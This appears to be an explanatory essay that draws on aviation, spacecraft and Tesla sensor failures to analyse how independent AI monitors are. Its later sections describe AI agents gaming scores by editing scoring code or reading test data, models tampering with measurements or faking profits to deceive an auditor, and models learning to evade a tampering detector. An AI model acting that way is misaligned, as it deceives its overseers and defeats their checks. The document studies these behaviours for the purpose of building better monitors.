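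A faulty unit was less likely to trigger the protections wrongly near the ground. Below 500 feet, the main stall protection acted only after the measured angle of attack had been high for two seconds, and by then the computers would have rejected a unit that was continuously wrong. The second protection worked only at high speed.

Each flight control computer also did its calculations twice, on separate processors with software written by different teams. This protects against a broken processor or a programming mistake. But both teams worked from the same specification, so the duplication couldn't be expected to correct a flaw in the method itself.

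Airbus first told crews how to switch off a unit that behaved like this. It then redesigned the software, removing the 1.2-second memory and adding a check that rejects a sensor whose readings oscillate. The unit's manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, tried comparing outgoing values and labels with the expected ones, but this interfered with the unit's most time-critical work, so the company strengthened an existing test of the outgoing data instead.

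### Two frozen sensors against a healthy one

While developing the A330, Airbus identified another way the comparison could fail. If two sensors were wrong by similar amounts at the same time, the computers would reject the correct one. According to the ATSB, Airbus considered two simultaneous failures "extremely improbable".

Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two angle-of-attack sensors did fail together on another Airbus model, the A320, which processes the angle of attack differently. The aircraft was on a test flight at the end of its lease, as XL Airways Germany flight 888T. Three days earlier, a maintenance company had rinsed it without protecting the sensors. Water got into at least two of the three and froze at cruise altitude, FlightGlobal reported, citing the findings of the BEA, France's accident investigator.

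The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check its low-speed protection. The two frozen sensors gave matching readings that did not show the angle of attack rising, so the protection could not work as intended. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the BEA concluded that the crew did not know the sensors were blocked.

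A shared cause can make a double failure far more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor freezes on one flight in 100,000. If the freezes were independent, a given pair would freeze on the same flight once in 10 billion flights. But if one freeze in ten came from a rinse that wetted both sensors, the pair would freeze together about once in a million flights, or 10,000 times as often.

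Analytical redundancy might have exposed the frozen sensors. In steady level flight, the angle of attack has to increase as the aircraft slows, so software could estimate it from airspeed and weight. The gap between that estimate and the frozen readings would have grown as the test went on.

Some of the BEA's recommendations concerned the flight itself, including a call for clearer European rules on which non-commercial flights an airline may carry out. The crew had improvised the demonstration and did not stop at the speeds listed in their test programme. The ice in the angle-of-attack sensors did not affect those speeds, so they were also an independent signal.

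### Two landers with working altimeters

An aircraft can often switch off a doubtful function and keep flying, but a spacecraft that is already descending has to keep using some estimate of its height. Two landers crashed after their altimeters, which were both working, disagreed with other height estimates.

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars. On 19 October 2016, it swung under its parachute faster than ESA's simulations had predicted, and the sensor that measured its rotation reached the highest rate it could report. The software kept adding up that maximum rate for too long, as though the lander were still turning that fast. According to ESA's inquiry (2017), the resulting estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees and showed the lander almost upside down.

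The software needed that orientation to calculate the height from the radar altimeter. If the radar measures a distance *d* along a line tilted from the vertical by an angle *θ*, the height is

*h* = *d* cos *θ*

When a lander hangs straight down, *θ* is 0 and the height equals the distance. When *θ* is 165 degrees, its cosine is −0.97, so a distance of 3,700 m becomes a height of about −3,600 m.

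Schiaparelli had a consistency check that compared the radar's measurements with the motion estimated from the other sensors. It correctly found a mismatch that lasted more than five seconds, but the software then used the radar anyway because the lander could not land without it. No check tested the estimated orientation or rejected a height below the ground. The software released the parachute and ran the thrusters for only about three seconds, although they should have run for about 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 km.

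The inquiry listed an insufficient approach to fault detection, isolation and recovery among the root causes. It recommended simple plausibility checks for later landers, such as checking that the height isn't negative and hasn't changed by several kilometres in a second.

In the second case, the sensor was working correctly. Hakuto-R Mission 1, built by the Japanese company ispace, attempted to land on the Moon in April 2023. On its way down it passed over a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater, so the measured height suddenly increased. The new reading differed so much from the lander software's own estimate that the software classified the altimeter as faulty.

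ispace explained in May 2023 that it had included this filter so the lander could keep going if an altimeter failed. Because the filter had excluded the correct readings, the lander estimated that it had reached the surface when it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

The filter was an innovation test like the one in Low and colleagues' satellite navigation software. Its prediction was wrong because it did not allow for the cliff. ispace had changed the landing site after the main design review, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. ispace responded by changing the software and simulating a wider range of terrain for later missions.

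The two landers responded to a mismatch in opposite ways. Schiaparelli kept using its altimeter but combined the reading with a false orientation, while Hakuto-R discarded its altimeter reading and relied on a false height estimate. A third source, such as a terrain map for Hakuto-R or a basic limit on height for Schiaparelli, might have shown which estimate to use.

### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

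Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. It uses only cameras to monitor the road. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, and it introduced software to detect when the cameras were degraded and warn the driver.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. It first described the suspected problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, it had narrowed the suspected problem to the detector. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) defines the problem as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

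In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses in which the detector missed the impairment or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same bad images could therefore keep the system from detecting both the obstacle and the need for a warning.

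In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, and NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. In July it sent Tesla 24 requests for information. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September. When NHTSA issued the memo in August, the investigation was still open and the agency had not established a defect.

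### Tesla's response

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to NHTSA, Tesla itself concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. It might not have prevented them, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to respond and does so.

Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has asked for test results, a list of the vehicles and software versions that use it, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

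Most of Tesla's detailed reply is confidential. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that publishing the marked parts of its first response would help competitors and could let others damage its brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later reply is confidential in full. Outsiders therefore know Tesla's position mainly from its public statements and NHTSA's summaries.

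It also isn't publicly known what the detector measures. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks how FSD identifies poor visibility, giving confidence scores and sensor monitoring as examples, and what threshold "on the confidence value" triggers an alert. That value could come from the model that looks for vehicles, which would make it the kind of confidence signal that often fails on corrupted images. It could also come from a separate model that judges the images, which would be closer to Aher's camera-health monitor. Because the source isn't known, the crashes can't be counted as failures of a driving model's own confidence.

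In the letter, NHTSA also asks about the choice of threshold. It asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real problems. It also requests the number of correct and false alarms for the old and new versions of the detector, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust.

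Even when the system detects a problem, the driver has to notice the warning. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA is asking why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested their effect on drivers. The agency is also asking whether Tesla's advertising is accurate, citing a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes that has less reason to watch for fog when no alert appears.

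NHTSA has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Radar could provide an independent signal, because glare doesn't affect it and fog affects it much less than it affects a camera. But the title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

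### What case reports can establish

An accident report can prove that a failure is possible and show how several minor weaknesses combine to cause it. The Qantas pitch-downs required a rare fault in one unit, false data labelled as valid, and a second spike at a specific moment after the first. Tests with one spike at a time would not have found the flaw. Airbus also missed it in its reviews, simulations and safety analysis, partly because nobody had seen the unit fail in this way.

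Case reports provide much less evidence about how often such failures happen. The ATSB's figures are unusually good. The unit's fault occurred three times in over 128 million hours of operation, or about once in 43 million hours. But with only three events, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about once in 15 million hours to once in 207 million. This interval also assumes that the events were independent, although two of the three involved the same unit.

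Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a comparable rate for its cars yet. NHTSA has asked the company for the missing denominator, monthly mileage in each driving mode. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that data limitations prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Investigators also see mainly the cases in which a check failed, because there is usually nothing to investigate when a filter removes a false reading and the flight continues normally. The A330's filter let a false reading change the aircraft's path only once in over 28 million flight hours, and the ATSB calls it generally very effective. Someone who knew only about flight 72 might wrongly conclude that the filter made the aircraft less safe.

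An accident can't show that a different monitor would have done better overall. Engineers can replay the recorded data and find a rule that would have prevented that crash. With a looser filter, Hakuto-R might have accepted the correct height after it crossed the cliff, but on another mission the same filter might accept readings from a broken altimeter. To choose between the two filters, engineers would need to test both on many descents, including some over rough ground with a healthy altimeter and some with a faulty one.

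## Evidence on checks outside the model

The second sensor on a 737 MAX could have revealed the fault because it measured the same angle separately. Alignment monitoring, the detection of AI behaviour that departs from what developers or users intend, needs separate measurements for the same reason. But unlike an aircraft, an AI system may itself corrupt the monitor's inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection and ELK* illustrates this with a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. If someone tampers with the cameras, the diamond can appear safe after it has gone.

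### Four tests of independence

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, to pay its suppliers, and someone sends the agent a forged invoice. Four questions help to judge whether a monitor would catch the mistake:

1. Does the monitor read the same input as the agent? A second model that reads the forged invoice gets the same convincing document.
2. Does it share training data or errors with the agent? Two models may have learned the same misconception.
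3. Does it depend on the agent's account? A report that the agent checked the supplier's details is weak evidence that it did.
4. Does it read something the agent can alter? An agent that can write to the payment log can change the log.

A "yes" means that one fault could affect both the agent and the monitor, though the monitor can still be useful. The table gives the usual answers, which depend on what the model can access.

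| Check | Same input? | Shared training or errors? | Depends on the model's account? | Can the model alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the input | No | No | No | Only with access to the records |
| Quality of the input | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Second source for the same fact | No | Only if both copied one source | No | Only with write access |
| Files or system state | No | No | No | Yes, if it can write to them |
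| Predicted against observed outcome | The prediction may use it | The prediction may | Only if the model makes the prediction | Yes, if it can reach the sensors |
| Another model's judgement | Usually | Usually | Often | It writes the text that the judge reads |

A model's account can be unreliable even if the model has no incentive to hide anything. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tested 19 models by changing their answers while they were still writing them. Surprisal, which measures how improbable the text is according to the model, rose after the change in all 19, but almost none of them reported any tampering. When a model did mention something odd, it attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. A simple program that kept its own copy of the output could have found the change by comparing the two texts.

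### The input and its origin

A quality check, such as one for brightness, can catch visible damage that the model's confidence misses, but not a clean forgery.

A provenance check looks at where an input came from and whether anyone has changed it since. With a digital signature, for example, software can verify that an invoice came from a particular supplier's system and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature either matches or doesn't, so the result has no noise and needs no threshold. However, content with a valid signature can still be wrong. A supplier can sign an invoice for goods it never sent, and a trustworthy camera can photograph the wrong object. Many genuine documents also have no signature, so rejecting all unsigned invoices would raise many false alarms.

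A second source for the same fact can catch some false content that a signature can't. The agent's software could compare the invoice with the original order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. This works only if the sources are independent. If an earlier forged invoice had changed the supplier's bank details in the company's database, the next forgery would match the database.

### When two monitors miss the same failures

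Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If their misses have a correlation *ρ* and each monitor misses a share *p*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both monitors miss a failure is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second monitor still removes almost half of the misses, but an engineer who assumed independence would expect only 1% to remain.

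Engineers can estimate the correlation by running both monitors on the same known failures. Out of 200 failures, independent monitors would both miss about 2, while the correlated pair would both miss about 11. The estimate may not hold for kinds of failure missing from the test set.

For a larger group of *n* monitors, a common summary is the effective number:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The effective number of monitors is the number of independent monitors whose average would vary as little as the group's. Two monitors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.33. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between monitors, so even a thousand monitors with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two.

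### How often language models share mistakes

A second language model is often the easiest monitor to add, and several studies have measured how independent such a monitor would be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they made the same mistake.

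Judges also favour models that resemble them, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges tested still showed this preference after the results were adjusted for accuracy.

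In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

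Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. A model that disagrees with the majority on one of these items may still have a reasonable reading of it. However, the effective number for human annotators was 5.8, so people's disagreements with the majority overlapped much less than the models' did.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included more recent models. Each judge chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a collection with known preferred answers.

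| Judges | Mean accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Using different companies' models did not make the errors more independent. GPT, Claude and Grok made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, since the error correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. The mixed panel was the most independent, as measured by effective number, but the three strongest models were more accurate on these pairs. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was right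 more often (71.3% against 68.0%).

Some of the correlation between strong models' errors may come from wrong labels. Suppose 4% of the reference answers are wrong, and each judge independently makes a real mistake on 4% of pairs. Each judge would then appear to be right about 92% of the time, and the apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, because good judges would all be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors had a small effect, but they tested this on the open models, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect.

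Models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research typically found among people. The comparison is rough because the people answered different questions, and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

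### Reading an answer through a second model

A second model can still help when the first is confidently and repeatedly wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) studies these "self-consistent errors". The researchers took a model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

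Tan and colleagues then compared ways of detecting both kinds of error. Their cross-model method gives the question and the first model's answer to a second model, and trains a probe on the second model's activations. The final score is a weighted average of the outputs of this probe and a similar probe on the first model. The table gives the error-detection AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, with Qwen2.5-14B as the second model.

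| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the first model | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes on both models | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Agreement among samples did slightly worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors, as expected when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. The second model's activations added useful information, but the probes need labelled answers for training and access to both models' weights.

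The gain from adding a second model may depend more on its strength than on whether it comes from a different family. In detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on trivia, a probe on that model alone had an AUROC of 0.866. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.871 with a Qwen model and 0.883 with a Llama model. With second models of about 70 billion parameters, it rose to 0.938 and 0.951. Using Llama instead of Qwen added about 0.01, while using the larger models added about 0.07.

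A second model often avoids the first one's mistake, but when both are wrong, they tend to be wrong in the same way. Tan and colleagues say that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models. In free-text answers, they found that a second model repeated between 5% and 29% of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, depending on the model and the questions. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and offered a few possible answers, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

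None of these questions came with a corrupted document. If both models had read the same false passage, the overlap would probably have been larger.

### Questions on which every output score fails

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts wrong answers by the signals that could reveal them. The name comes from the initials of the four types.

| Type | Same answer in every sample? | Token probability | Signals that should catch it |
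|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | High | Agreement among samples, another model |
| Entrenched | Yes | High | Only an independently trained model |
| Confabulation | No | Low | All three |
| Knotted | Yes | Low | Token probability, another model |

Under this scheme, whether adding a signal helps depends on the kind of error. Token probability gives information beyond sample agreement when the error is knotted, but not when it is entrenched.

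Chauhan also found questions on which all three signals failed. Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received 500 questions that have no answer, and they made up answers to 88% to 93% of them. Chauhan tried 15 scores on each model's replies, and even the best score of each kind had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance level. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores were below 0.5. Judges from other companies did no better, which Chauhan attributes to a gap in knowledge that all the models share.

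The explanation is less certain than the result. Chauhan argues that the models invented the same answer each time with high confidence. For GPT-4o and Gemini, however, the agreement score used to sort the replies was the same for every reply, so it couldn't show whether the invented answers repeated. There were also few good replies to compare with the bad ones, only 36 for Llama.

A probe on Llama's final layer did no better than chance, but one on layer 8 reached 0.63, so Chauhan limits the claim to scores based on outputs. Chauhan recommends checking the question first, then either refusing unanswerable questions or searching for more information. This input check could work even if every judgement of the answer fails.

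### Files, system state and logs

When an agent acts on a computer, checking the result of its action is often better than judging its answer. If an agent reports that it has paid an invoice, the bank's ledger shows whether it has. This check doesn't require understanding how the agent reached its decision.

*RewardHackingAgents* (2026) applies outside checks to agents that build machine-learning models and receive a single score for the result. An agent could raise that score by changing the program that calculates it or by reading test data that it shouldn't see. The benchmark gives each run a fresh workspace, tracks every change to the code and logs which files the agent opens. A monitor can use these records to check what happened during the run without relying on the score the agent reports, but the records are independent only if the agent can't edit them.

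Logs can show that a run failed without showing why. In *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026), a group of software components had to update a particular record. In the faulty runs, one of nine components chose a reference to the wrong record. The later steps worked correctly on that record until a final check found the mismatch. Five language models read the logs and had to say whether the run had failed and where the fault began.

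With complete logs, detection was almost perfect, and the models identified the exact step in 33.8% to 97.2% of faulty runs. Zhu and Pu then reduced the logs to what common monitoring formats record, such as the sequence of steps and whether each succeeded. The F1 score for detection, which accounts for both missed faults and false alarms, stayed at 99.5% or higher, but the models identified the right step at most 0.5% of the time. They usually identified the update to the wrong record, which was only a symptom of the fault.

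In a second test, Zhu and Pu removed one kind of information at a time. Without the content of the components' decisions, no model found the right step in any run. Without the registry that links each reference to a record, accuracy was between 9% and 66%.

A log can show that a fault occurred without showing where it began, which is the difference between detecting a fault and isolating it. With the decisions removed from the log, two faults that began in different components could produce exactly the same log, like two faults with identical columns in a fault signature matrix. A model can't tell such faults apart from the log, so it should answer that the evidence is insufficient. Given detailed but ambiguous logs, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Asking the models to rule out other origins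 first reduced the rate to 0% for Claude and 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't change it for the other two. It also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's abstention rate from 24.3% to 34.0% on logs that did identify the origin.

Detection was easy here partly because the system had a final check with access to the correct record, and many real tasks have no such check. Finding the origin was also much harder in logs of natural failures from other agent systems, where the five models identified the decisive step in only 10% to 24% of cases, even with the full content.

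### Measurements that a model can tamper with

Comparing the observed outcome with the intended one works only if the measurements are accurate. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the diamond in the vault to test cases where they aren't. Short computer programs simulate a robber and a protector who act on a vault. Three measurements then check how much the contents shine, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". Some programs remove the diamond but make all three measurements positive, for instance by leaving a hard rock in its place and rewriting the code that measures shine and checks the description. The task is to distinguish these fake positives from real ones.

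Roger and colleagues provide two sets of examples. In the trusted set, the actions are simple and the measurements are always right. In the untrusted set, some measurements are false, and the detector's training data doesn't show which.

Comparing the measurements with each other gives a kind of residual. If two indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something is wrong. But when all three are false in the same way, the residual is zero, as it was for altimeters with a shared error. The most successful technique, probing for evidence of tampering, gets around this by learning from partial failures:

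1. Train a language model to predict the three measurements from the program.
2. Train a probe on its activations to tell programs whose measurements disagree from trusted programs.
3. Apply the probe to programs whose measurements are all positive, and flag those that resemble the inconsistent ones.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on the vault programs and 0.86 on stories in which an AI system might fake its profits and deceive an auditor. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* and got 0.985 and 0.961. They suspect that random differences in training explain the higher figures.

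The method needs failed attempts at tampering that leave evidence. Two other datasets in the benchmark have no such attempts, and the results on them were weaker. On one, where the task was to distinguish correct programs from those that merely passed their tests, no technique performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the right answers. The models were also poor at predicting the measurements in that dataset, so the missing evidence may not be the only reason for the weak results.

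A competent enough system might leave no failed attempts. Daniels and colleagues' own method, ACE, doesn't need them. It trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted examples but confidently disagree on some of the untrusted ones. One can then learn to recognise a real diamond while the other learns to recognise positive measurements. On the vault programs, ACE came within about 0.01 of the tampering probe without using any untrusted measurements, but it did less well on the stories.

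In all of these tests, the researchers created the false measurements themselves, with code templates or by prompting another model, and most of the models they tested were small. The experiments therefore show that a model's activations can contain evidence of tampering, but not that they would if a capable model had learned to tamper by itself.

The benchmark also assumes that the measurements would be sufficient if nobody interfered with them. Its developers state this assumption in a later post, *Measurement Tampering Detection as a Special Case of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and concede that they have no precise definition of tampering. A critic responding to *Benchmarks for Measurement Tampering Detection*, the post that introduced the work, argues that nobody can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks. For example, it's hard to name three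 measurements of whether legal advice was sound, though a vault can easily have three sensors.

### Where the comparison with residuals breaks down

A second source, a digital signature, a ledger entry and an observed outcome can all act as residuals, because each provides a separate measurement to compare with the input or the result. Another model's judgement of the same document provides no separate measurement, because that model relies on the same input.

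Residuals also need a model of normal behaviour. A program can check exactly whether an invoice's total equals the sum of its items. But no equation predicts the right summary of a contract, and two good summaries may share few sentences, so a large difference from the expected text is weak evidence of a fault.

One substitute for a model's own confidence is mechanistic anomaly detection, which learns what normal processing looks like inside the model. *Concrete Empirical Research Projects in Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* defines the goal as flagging outputs that a model produces "for unusual reasons" compared with a reference set of inputs. EleutherAI trained models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". According to its *MAD Research Update*, a simple detector distinguished the two kinds of prompt with an average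 AUROC of 0.95.

*MAD Research Update 2* reports much worse detection on non-arithmetic tasks after a switch from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. Llama still behaved differently for Alice and Bob, but its activations in the two cases were closer together. An engineer who moves a residual to a new machine can refit it with healthy data, but healthy data from Llama wouldn't reveal that the abnormal behaviour leaves a weaker trace in the new model.

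Unlike an altimeter, a model trained to avoid alarms may also change its errors in response to the monitor. Commenters on the 2023 post argue that if developers penalise whatever a tampering detector flags, the model may settle on behaviour that the detector doesn't recognise but that has most of the same effects. A defender of the approach replies that tampering may be so distinct inside the model that a fixed detector would still find it. No experiment described here settles the disagreement.

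For the same reason, an error correlation measured before training may not hold afterwards. Keeping some data and some monitors out of training partly addresses this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies groups of judges, specifies one set of prompts for putting the judges' scores on a common scale and others for training and final evaluation. This prevents the rescaling from hiding part of the effect of training.

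### What an extra check costs

Each added monitor brings its own false alarms. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 tasks and fails at 100 of them. One monitor catches 90 of the failures and raises false alarms on 495 (5%) of the 9,900 successful tasks. A second monitor that has the same error rates and can raise an alarm by itself could add up to 495 more false alarms.

| Second monitor | Extra failures caught | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra failure caught |
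|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses and false alarms | 9 | 470 | 52 |
| Misses correlated at 0.5, false alarms independent | 4.5 | 470 | 104 |
| Misses and false alarms both correlated at 0.5 | 4.5 | 235 | 52 |

The worst combination is a pair of monitors that miss the same failures but raise false alarms on different tasks. If both kinds of error are equally correlated, the second monitor catches fewer extra failures and adds fewer false alarms, but the number of false alarms per extra failure caught stays the same.

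Even a detector with a good AUROC can raise far more false alarms than correct ones when failures are rare. If its scores for real and fake positives follow normal distributions with the same spread, then at an AUROC of 0.985, a threshold that catches 90% of the fakes also flags about 3.7% of the real positives. If 100 out of 10,000 positive results are fake, this threshold produces 90 correct alarms and about 370 false ones. At an AUROC of 0.961, catching the same share of fakes produces about 1,100 false alarms.

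Developers rarely report such figures for deployed systems. The Internet Engineering Task Force's draft *Anomaly Detection Evaluation* (2026) mentions a network monitoring system whose developers counted 52 false positives against 20 service disruptions. It points out that the documentation gives no way to decide whether that ratio is acceptable.

A brightness check or a signature takes almost no computation. Each extra judge requires another model run, and in Kohli's panel the last four of the nine judges added only 0.22 to the effective number of judges. A second sensor or a human inspection costs more, but may be the only source of information that the corruption hasn't reached. Complete logs take up storage and may contain private information, but reduced logs would be enough if operators only needed to know that something had failed.

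Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring both monitors to agree before the system stops. If the monitors' errors are independent, false alarms in the example fall from 5% to 0.25%, but the system misses 19% of failures instead of 10%. The higher miss rate may be acceptable when the failure is a misfiled document that someone can correct later, but not when it is a payment that nobody can reverse.
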